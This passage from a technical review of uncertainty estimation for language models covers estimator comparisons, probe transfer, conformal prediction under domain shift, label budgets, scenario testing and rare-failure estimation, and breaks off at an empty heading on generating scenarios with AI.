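| $p(1-p)$ alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient norm alone | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| $p(1-p)$ and gradient norm combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The gradient norm was close to chance on trivia, perhaps because a model can learn a false fact so firmly that small changes to its weights make no difference. The combined estimate did best on TruthfulQA, where a true answer often competes with a popular false one, but most of its performance came from $p(1-p)$, which requires only token probabilities.

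Gradient norms have no natural scale and are not comparable between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on estimates from three of four models and applied it to the fourth, it did no better than chance. They conclude that results vary too much between models and runs to judge individual answers reliably.

### How the methods compare

Ou and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, testing 21 methods on five models and three datasets: TriviaQA, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming tasks of HumanEval. Sixteen of the methods could score answers given without written reasoning, while the other five require it. The researchers reached DeepSeek-V3 through an interface and ran only seven text-based methods on it.

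Deg and EigV came first in the overall ranking for answers without reasoning. That ranking covers four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) and averages seven metrics. The AUROC figures below show how much the best method depends on the model and the task. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's judgement of its own answer.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | HumanEval, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K with reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B |
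|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| EigV | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| BSDetector | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Stated probability | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

On TriviaQA, Deg and EigV were clearly best for the Llama model, but P(True) and the probability of the answer were better for Qwen3-4B. Ou and colleagues suggest that self-judgement methods depend on how well a model can assess its own answers, which the Qwen models did better than the Llama models.

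Agreement did not help with Qwen3-4B's programs. Two correct programs can look different, and a model that compares the meanings of sentences may not classify them as equivalent. The same weakness appeared with DeepSeek-V3, where the agreement measure Deg had an AUROC of 0.41 on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so its figures are uncertain by about five points in either direction.

Written reasoning made the largest difference. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B got nearly every GSM8K problem wrong, so there were few right answers for any method to identify. With it, the model solved about 70%, and the AUROC of Deg rose from 0.46 to 0.88. Agreement between answers becomes informative because correct calculations lead to the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. On HumanEval, reasoning slightly worsened the average results. Developers therefore need to test estimators on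 their own model and task, with the prompts they will use in practice.

### What a correction can repair

An estimator's raw calibration can be a poor guide to its value. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, P(True) ranked the answers much better than the stated probability did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.73, but its ECE was worse, at 0.53 against 0.20. A developer could correct P(True)'s scale using labelled questions from the same source, which would probably make it the better estimator on both measures. The overall ranking by Ou and colleagues includes three calibration metrics, so it partly reflects differences in scale that such a correction could remove.

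However, rescaling can't separate answers that share a score. If a model repeats a right answer ten times on one question and a wrong answer ten times on another, semantic entropy is zero for both. Similarly, Liang and colleagues point out that an estimator that reads only the visible output can't distinguish two internal states that produce the same output, even if only one of them goes with a right answer.

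The missing information can sometimes come from outside the model. In the first section's example, a model stated 70% confidence in every answer but was right more often on chemistry than on law. If the system also records the subject, it can assign 90% confidence to the chemistry answers and 50% to the legal ones, which raises AUROC on an even mixture of the two subjects from 0.50 to 0.74. A second model or a database of facts can also supply missing information.

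Providers can also share more information from inside a model without retraining it. They could return token probabilities, or they could run a probe on their own servers that estimates confidence from the model's hidden states. They would return only the probe's estimate, so customers would not need access to the weights.

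## Do the estimates hold when a model moves to a new domain?

Uncertainty estimates often do not hold when a model moves to a new domain. Even models trained with the calibration reward RLCR were much less well calibrated on other datasets than on the ones they were trained on. Engineers can correct for some changes using unlabelled questions from the new domain. Correcting for others requires answers that someone has checked, though a few hundred are often enough.

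### How a calibrated score breaks

Suppose a model answers tax questions and attaches 80% confidence to every answer. Two-thirds of the questions are simple and the rest are hard. The model gets 90% of the simple ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the score is calibrated.

The firm then opens a second office, where two-thirds of the questions are hard. The model is as accurate as before on each kind of question, but its overall accuracy falls to 70%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, or input shift, which means that the mix of questions changes while the relation between question and answer stays the same.

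Now suppose the questions stay the same but a new tax law makes a quarter of the previously right answers wrong, so accuracy falls to 60%. This shift in the relation between input and answer is harder to notice because the questions look the same as before.

The form of the task can also change. If the firm asks for letters that each contain five facts, and each fact has an independent 80% chance of being right, only 33% of the letters will be error-free. The score may still be accurate for single facts, but it greatly overstates the chance that a letter is correct. A new format can also change the signals used to compute the score, since token probabilities behave differently in a paragraph than in a one-word answer.

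Moving a model to a new domain usually combines these changes. A model moved from American to Canadian tax law gets different questions, and some familiar questions have different answers.

### Which internal signals carry over

Probes, which use a model's internal state to predict whether its answer is correct, often do worse on new types of question. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how well probes trained on 19 different internal features transfer between datasets, using five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They took about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets: three short-answer, two yes-or-no and two multiple-choice. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on one dataset and tested it on held-out questions from that dataset and on the other six.

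The features differ greatly in size. A hidden state averaged over layers and tokens contains thousands of numbers. The lookback ratio has one number for each attention head, which measures how much the head attends to the question compared with the answer so far. A compact feature called internal variance has only three numbers: the entropy of the token probabilities and two measures of how much the model's layers differ. One of these is the circular variance,

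$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l\rVert} \right\rVert,$$

where $\bar h_l$ is the average hidden state after layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. It is 0 if all the hidden states point in the same direction and 0.29 for two states at right angles.

The table gives AUROC. The first column of results averages all five models, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B.

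| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same answer format | New answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged hidden state | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The larger features still did better than internal variance on new datasets with the same answer format. Internal variance did better only when the format changed, for instance from short answers to multiple choice. A developer who moves a probe from one trivia collection to another therefore has little reason to stop using the hidden states. Larger probes improved results for some weak features on familiar data but generally did worse on unfamiliar data.

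A feature can also be too compact. One of the layer measures, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.53 on familiar data but 0.66 on new formats. Srey and colleagues attribute the increase to instability. A probe given only one number mainly learns whether high values mean "right" or "wrong", and probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

Training a new probe takes relatively few labels. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came with the first 128 to 256 labelled questions. Those questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the figure applies to training a new probe in the new domain. It doesn't show how many labels an old probe would need to adapt.

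In a second experiment, subject, format and length all changed together. Models wrote short texts about 500 people, books, cities, films and other topics. One language model split the texts into single claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. For Qwen3-8B, a hidden-state probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on biographies of the same kind, but only 0.62 on average across eight other sets. One of the eight was a second collection of biographies, written from a slightly different prompt, where the probe reached only 0.65. The judge had reference texts for the first collection but not for the others, so less reliable labels may explain some of the drop. Training on 256 biography claims instead of 64 raised AUROC by 0.13 on biographies of the same kind, but by only 0.04 on the other sets.

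Probes trained on all seven question datasets did better on the eight sets, with an average of 0.68 for internal variance. But the entropy of the token probabilities also reached 0.68 without any training, and on Gemma-3-12B the untrained scores were slightly better. A ready-made probe is thus a reasonable starting point in a domain without labels, but so far it is hardly better than a score computed from probabilities the model already produces when it answers. Customers who can't see a model's internal state can run its text through an open model and probe that instead. Probing Qwen3-4B on Qwen3-8B's texts worked about as well as probing Qwen3-8B itself.

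### Conformal prediction

None of these probes comes with a guarantee. Split conformal prediction does: it turns the scores of any finished model into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each question an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
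3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the system returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it returns the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.97, it returns only that one.

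With $n$ calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the guarantee is

$$P\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof starts by pooling the new case with the 99 old ones. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the odds, the new case's error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time, and ties can only raise that figure. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

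The 90% is an average over cases. In the tax example, coverage could be 95% on simple questions and 80% on hard ones, which averages to 90% at the first office. Someone who asks only hard questions gets 80% coverage. The figure also averages over the calibration cases the firm might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage of any one cutoff typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

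At the second office, where hard questions are twice as common as simple ones, the same cutoff covers only 85% of cases. The coverage guarantee no longer applies because it assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, and a new case is now more likely to be hard and so to have a high error score.

### Reweighting the old cases

If only the mix of questions has changed, the firm can reweight its old cases to match the new mix. Each case gets a weight $r(x)$, which is how much more common such questions are in the new domain. At the second office, hard questions are twice as common as before and simple ones half as common, so the weights are 2 and 0.5. The cutoff is now the smallest $q$ for which

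$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le q]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i) + r(x)} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $s_i$ is the error score of old case $i$ and $x$ is the new question. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. With the correct weights, it restores the guarantee, provided that the relation between question and answer has not changed. Reweighting can't help after the tax law changes, because the old cases are all marked against the old law.

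Uneven weights also reduce the amount of information in the old cases. A common measure is the effective sample size, $(\sum r_i)^2 / \sum r_i^2$. For 66 simple and 33 hard questions with the weights above, it is 66, so the 99 cases provide about as much information as 66 equally weighted ones.

The weights are easy to find in this example because it has only two kinds of question. For ordinary text, an engineer can train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and turn its output into weights. But if the classifier separates the two domains almost perfectly, the new question's weight $r(x)$ becomes so large that no cutoff satisfies the condition. The system must then return every possible answer, which is valid but useless.

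Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, make two changes to avoid this. They first represent each question by 384 numbers that capture its meaning and train the classifier on those. They then replace the new question's weight with the largest weight of any old case. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because coverage can fall below $1-\alpha$ by up to an amount that depends on how much the error scores of old and new cases differ. Measuring that difference requires labels from the new domain.

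They tested the method on multiple-choice questions from 17 subject groups, calibrating on one group and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs for all 16 open models, and on more than half the pairs for several of them. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where coverage had been lowest, but it made the prediction sets somewhat larger and left some pairs below 90%. The models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Falcon.

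A similar problem arises when developers train a model on one subject after another. Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way and tested them on mixtures of the subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, coverage was too high when the test was dominated by geography, the easiest subject and the last one trained on, and too low when it was dominated by entertainment.

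Their correction starts by estimating the new mix. A program assigns each unlabelled question to the subject it most resembles, and the researchers correct for the program's known mistakes. Suppose it assigns 90% of history questions to history, along with 20% of science questions. If it assigns 55% of a new batch to history, the true share $h$ satisfies

$$0.9h + 0.2(1-h) = 0.55,$$

so half of the batch is history. In the experiments, the estimated number of questions per subject was off by 1% to 11%, and reweighting with these estimates brought coverage close to the target. The method assumes that every new question belongs to a subject already among the calibration cases, so it offers nothing for an entirely new subject.

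High coverage can require large answer sets on open-ended questions. In the balanced trivia test, the average set contained 3.4 answers at 90% coverage and 8.0 at 95%, even though the system could decline questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Zhou and Cheng could reuse the calibration questions and their answer key after each round of fine-tuning, but they had to sample new answers because the model had changed.

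### Controlling the error rate

A system that abstains gives one answer or none, so its users need a limit on errors more than they need coverage. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends conformal prediction to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. An example is the share of a text's false claims that a filter lets through. The developer chooses the least cautious setting $\lambda$ for which

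$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on that case is at most $\alpha$. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, the old losses may add up to 9. When the loss is 1 for each set that misses the right answer, this allows nine misses and gives the same cutoff as before, the 90th smallest score.

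The error rate among the answers given doesn't fit this scheme, since a stricter threshold can raise it by removing mostly right answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use the same name for a different test that does suit this rate. They look for the most permissive confidence threshold at which they can be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the answers given are wrong. If none of $m$ answered calibration questions is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is

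$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

This drops below 10% only at $m = 29$. With 25 labelled cases, no threshold can pass, even if the model makes no mistakes.

Salem and colleagues set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and applied them to the easier science questions of ARC-Challenge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the system answered 29% of the ARC questions with the transferred threshold and about 70% with a threshold set on ARC itself. The table shows how the share answered rose as the researchers added labelled ARC questions.

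| Calibration data | No ARC labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro and ARC pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

With 100 or more ARC labels, including the MMLU-Pro data made results worse, because the many MMLU-Pro cases outweighed the ARC cases and kept the threshold too strict. Reweighting the MMLU-Pro cases gave 38% without any ARC labels, so reweighting was worth doing only when ARC labels were very scarce.

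For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the MMLU-Pro calibration certified no answers on ARC. The procedure certified none on MMLU-Pro either, where both models got more than 56% of the questions wrong, so there was no usable threshold to carry over. A second transfer, between two sets of open trivia questions, also certified no answers, even with 500 labels from the new dataset. It is more likely that no threshold on these models' scores could meet the 10% limit than that the calibration failed to transfer.

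A threshold calibrated on a harder domain rejects too many correct answers, and calibrating on an easier one lets the model give too many wrong answers. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, 23% of its answers were wrong. Changing the prompt can also make a threshold unreliable. When they asked the same model to reason step by step and kept the old threshold, the error rate was 20%. Recalibrating lowered it to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

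A milder change can also push the error rate above the 10% limit. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half the questions were hard. When they used another model's scores to define difficulty, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty cut this to 2%. Much of that benefit seems to come from answering fewer questions. In a related comparison, a single threshold did about as well when it was set so that the model answered equally few.

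Even on unchanged ARC data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the target was 5%. One likely reason is that the bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, whereas the procedure tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Random variation in the test questions would add to the excess.

### When a score changes its meaning

Even a well-chosen threshold relies on higher confidence scores still meaning better answers, and that can fail too. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the probability of Qwen3-4B's answers separated correct ones from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.74 on TriviaQA but 0.33 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. On PopQA, a wrong answer usually had a higher probability than a correct one.

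A small network trained on labelled answers from each dataset converted the raw score into a probability of being right. ECE fell from 0.64 to 0.06 on TriviaQA and from 0.80 to 0.06 on PopQA. AUROC on PopQA rose to 0.69, mostly because the network learned to reverse the ranking. Temperature scaling could not have done this because it never changes the order of the options.

Local labels can't rescue a score that carries no information about correctness in the new domain. For any continuous score,

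$$\left|\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $I$ is the mutual information between the score and correctness, measured with natural logarithms. If accuracy is 50% and $I$ is 0.02, AUROC must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Gemma-2-9B's judgement of its own answers to science questions was such a case. Refitting cut its ECE from 0.38 to 0.03, but its AUROC stayed at 0.48.

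### Estimates without labels

Checked answers take time and money to produce, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In 2024, Young-Jin Park and colleagues at MIT proposed a reliability check that needs no labels. They trained several versions of a model. For each version, they found the reference examples whose internal representations were closest to that of a new input. If the versions shared many of these neighbours, they treated the input's representation as reliable. The check can be run before anyone has chosen a task for the model, but it requires several training runs, which makes it impractical for most users of today's large models.

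*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces a newer method that needs only two answers to each unlabelled question. The method records whether the two answers agree and fits a rising step function that converts a confidence score into the chance of agreement. A single pair gives little information about its question, but the average over many questions with similar scores is informative. Calibration used 400 questions per dataset, and the calibrated system generates only one answer to each new question. Across nine reasoning models and five tasks, the method substantially improved calibration against the true answers.

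However, its guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, so errors that a model repeats still receive high confidence. The method also cannot detect when the correct answer to a question changes. After the new tax law, the model would give the same answers as consistently as before, so the estimated confidence would not change while accuracy fell.

### How many labels the new domain needs

The required number depends on the aim. The figures below combine the experiments above with ordinary sampling error.

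| Aim | What the new domain must supply | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust to a new mix of familiar questions | Questions without answers | A few hundred |
| Notice that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70% | Checked answers | 100 |
| Train a new probe | Checked answers | 128 to 256 |
| Set a cutoff for 90% coverage, accurate to about 3 points | Checked answers | 100 |
| The same, accurate to about 1 point | Checked answers | 1,000 |
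| Show that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong | Checked answers | At least 29, and about 250 for Llama-3.1-8B to approach its full answer rate |

Stricter error limits require more checked answers. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 checked answers with no errors. For a 1% limit, the number is 299. Each group of users or subjects that needs its own guarantee needs its own set of checked answers. These should be a random sample of the cases the system will face, because a convenient sample of easy cases would again produce estimates that don't hold in the new domain.

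People need not do all the checking. In *From Signals to Transfer*, a language model that compared short science answers with an answer key agreed with a human on 94% of them, while a measure of word overlap agreed on 56%. But the same model marked every claim in a sample about books as true. Such mistakes would make the error rate look lower than it is and the threshold too permissive. Random mistakes had the opposite effect when Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels. The system became more cautious, and the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 57%. A developer who relies on an automatic judge therefore still needs people to check a sample of its verdicts in the new domain.

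## How can scenarios test a model's uncertainty before deployment?

Testers can run scenarios on any finished model, so scenario testing doesn't require developers to build in uncertainty quantification (UQ) from the start. Early planning still helps, because developers can then keep the test scenarios out of the training data and save earlier versions of the model, which some tests of rare failures require.

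### From a question to a scenario

A benchmark question has a fixed input and a fixed answer. A scenario is a specified situation of use whose conditions testers can vary. For a power grid, it might be a hot afternoon with high demand, little wind and one transformer out of service. Testers can change each of these conditions and see how the model's forecast and its range respond. A scenario test has five steps:

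1. State the conditions of use. Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles call these the operational design domain, which includes the roads, weather and times of day for which they designed the system.
2. List the factors that vary, and estimate how often each value occurs.
3. Generate ordinary cases, rare cases and cases outside the stated conditions.
4. Fix the criteria for passing before anyone sees a result.
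5. Run the model, and score both its answers and its uncertainty.

When a test case falls outside the stated conditions, the model doesn't have to answer it well, but it should report high uncertainty or abstain.

Testers can derive a single score for answers and uncertainty from the costs of acting on an answer. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, apply the abstention rule from the first section and take a weighted average of the resulting cost over all relevant rejection costs. With one choice of weights and many possible answers, a right answer at confidence $q$ costs $(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one costs $1+q^2$. This cost is 1 minus the reward in RLCR, the training method described earlier, so developers can use the same formula to train and test a model. Another choice of weights puts no limit on the penalty for confident errors, and they recommend it where accepting a wrong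 answer would have severe consequences.

### A grid model meets a rare fault

Suppose a model forecasts the power flow on a transmission line 15 minutes ahead, with a 90% range (the figures in this example are invented). The developer requires the range to contain the true flow in at least 87% of cases under each type of condition. In ordinary operation, the range must also average no more than 60 megawatts (MW) wide, because operators couldn't use a wider one. Testers run two versions of the model on 400 simulated scenarios for each type of condition.

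| Conditions | Share of operating time | Version A: width | Version A: coverage | Version B: width | Version B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 97% | 40 MW | 91% | 42 MW | 91% |
| Heat wave | 2.9% | 55 MW | 89% | 60 MW | 90% |
| Transformer fault | 0.1% | 45 MW | 52% | 160 MW | 90% |

Version A fails because its range hardly widens during a fault, when its errors are much larger. Its average coverage, weighted by operating time, is still 91%, so the problem isn't visible in the average. A random sample of 400 moments from the grid's history would probably contain no transformer fault. Version B may forecast the flow during a fault no better than version A, but operators can see from its wide range that they shouldn't rely on the forecast.

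### From the simulator to the live grid

For uses such as grid operation and fusion control, the National Academies propose three stages of testing.

| Stage | How the model runs | What testers can learn about its uncertainty | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | With a detailed simulator | Coverage in rare or dangerous situations | Errors in the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop | On the real control equipment | Effects of delays and faulty signals | Conditions that the test setup leaves out |
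| Shadow mode | On live inputs, with outputs logged but not used | Coverage in real conditions | Most rare faults, and the effects of acting on the output |

Shadow mode and the simulator can't replace each other. If a transformer fault affects 0.1% of 15-minute intervals, that is about 35 intervals a year, so collecting 400 in shadow mode would take more than 11 years. In the simulator, however, the "true" flow is whatever the simulator calculates, so a model trained on its data can have excellent coverage there and poor coverage on the real grid.

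The committee wants DOE programmes to set numerical criteria in advance. It requires models to meet them in the first two stages before full deployment, but doesn't state the same requirement for shadow mode. This is a weakness for UQ, since only shadow mode compares the model's ranges with outcomes on the live system.

The committee also asks for tests of interventions, such as operator actions, equipment faults and changes to a set point (the target value that a controller maintains). Suppose operators have always rerouted power when a line approached 450 MW. A model trained on their records may learn that the flow almost never exceeds 450 MW and give a narrow range below that level. If someone then uses the model to predict the flow without rerouting, both the forecast and the range can be badly wrong. The records can't expose this error because operators always rerouted, but a simulator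 can expose it by running the case without rerouting.

Testers would build these interventions from simulations and historical logs. They would also run the model in a closed loop, where its outputs affect its next inputs, and measure how often the system breaks its operating limits. The committee recommends combining UQ with such checks during pretraining and fine-tuning, so that developers can reject a model early if it only reproduces patterns in past data. That could save the cost of finishing a bad model, although the committee doesn't estimate how much.

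### How many scenarios a test needs

A model that passes $n$ independent scenarios without a failure has a failure rate below roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence, by the formula for error rates in the previous section. For 300 scenarios, this limit is about 1%.

A good model can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 scenarios without a failure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a sample size for tests that tolerate some failures:

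$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,\sigma + b\,\sigma_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate the developer expects, and $p_0$ is the limit, the highest acceptable failure rate. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at the expected rate and $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ at the limit. The values $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The value of $a$ depends on the chance of rejecting a model that is as good as expected, and $b$ on the chance of accepting one whose failure rate is at the limit. Each is 1.645 for a 5% chance. With an expected rate of 0.5%, a limit of 1% and a 5% chance of each mistake, the test needs about 3,100 scenarios.

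To check 90% coverage to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384.$$

(Wiesbrock also gives a simpler approximation, which leaves out the factor of 0.9 and requires 427 cases.) The 100 cases in the previous section gave a typical error of about 3 points, but keeping the error below 3 points 95% of the time takes almost four times as many. Testers need that many cases for each type of condition that has its own coverage requirement, which is why the grid example used 400 cases for each.

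Neither figure holds if the scenarios don't represent actual use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a system that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. He puts the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany at about four to three, which would make the accuracy there 90.7%. Both testers could have found this by weighting their results to match that ratio.

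Weighting can't correct for conditions that nobody tested. If a model passes 300 scenarios of ordinary operation, but 5% of its use involves untested conditions in which it fails 40% of the time, its overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the supposed limit of 1%.

The scenarios must also be independent. Suppose a tester makes 30 small variations of each of 10 situations, and the variations of a situation always pass or fail together. The 300 scenarios then provide only as much evidence as 10, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%.

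### Failures too rare to count

A failure rate of 1% is far too high for a model that handles millions of requests. At a million requests a day, even a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour nobody observed during development can become prominent once a model is in wide use.

A single run can miss harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

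If a model completes 2,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%. A test of that size also can't reliably distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 runs from one that fails once in 100,000, because both will usually show zero failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, sum this up as "zero is not a rate" and cite OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for one kind of failure.

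Researchers can estimate rare failures more cheaply by making them common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal state so that it produces harmful answers more often. They sample $k$ answers from the altered model and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the answer. An answer that the altered model produces 100 times as often counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

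ALE uses the versions of a model from before and after safety fine-tuning, here $M$ and $N$. It reverses the effect of fine-tuning on each next-token probability and then continues in the same direction:

$$\ln p_\alpha = \ln p_M + \alpha\,(\ln p_M - \ln p_N) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 0$ the original. At higher values, the failure becomes common enough to count. In one test, a version of Qwen3-8B had learned to write code that compares passwords securely. At $\alpha = 4.5$, it wrote insecure code in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the rate changes with $\alpha$, and the researchers extend that trend back to $\alpha = -1$ as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the rate fell fivefold each time $\alpha$ dropped by 1, for example, 12% would become about 1 in 58,000.

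Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. However, the trend may not be straight. The method also requires the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer who deletes that version can't use the method later.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They repeatedly shift computing effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in failure.

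Outsiders usually can't apply the first two methods to a closed model, because one needs the weights and the other needs full token probabilities from both versions. The methods could in principle estimate how often a model gives a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, which would directly test its uncertainty quantification. Angell's and Reichherzer's groups instead measured failures such as harmful answers and insecure code.

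### How confidence responds to wording and language

A model's confidence should stay the same when a tester rewords an instruction, and it should change when the answer changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested both properties with 10 confidence estimators and 11 language models. To test the first, they wrote ten versions of the instruction and compared confidence only where the answers had the same meaning. On science questions, the standard deviation of stated confidence across these versions averaged 0.01.

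But stated confidence also stayed nearly the same when the meaning of the answer changed. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence gap between answers with different meanings to the gap between equivalent answers. For stated confidence, the two gaps differed on average by only 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on PopQA. For P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, they differed by 0.18 and 0.25. An estimator can therefore seem reliable by responding to the difficulty of the question, even if it ignores the answer. In a simulation, such an estimator had an expected calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

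*Look It Up* (2025) also found that confidence was fairly stable when it asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two ways on 100 questions. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. A high correlation doesn't rule out a shift in level, because it would stay the same if one wording raised every score by ten points.

Changes in tone can shift a model's stated confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, added a remark before the question in tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Praise for an earlier answer raised stated confidence the most, but criticism and irrelevant sentences raised it too. Stated confidence also followed the models' token probabilities less closely. Scenarios should therefore include the conversation around a question as well as different wordings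 of it.

Changing the language has a larger practical effect. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that assign a probability to each option in a list, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. On matched questions in 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. A new threshold for Tamil could restore 95% accuracy, but with only 60% of questions answered, compared with 85% in English.

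The results in Tamil depended heavily on the choice of pretrained model. Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Additional training on Tamil examples reduced large losses but didn't eliminate them. A developer who runs scenarios in the intended languages before choosing a pretrained model can avoid a problem that is hard to fix later.

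### Generating scenarios with AI

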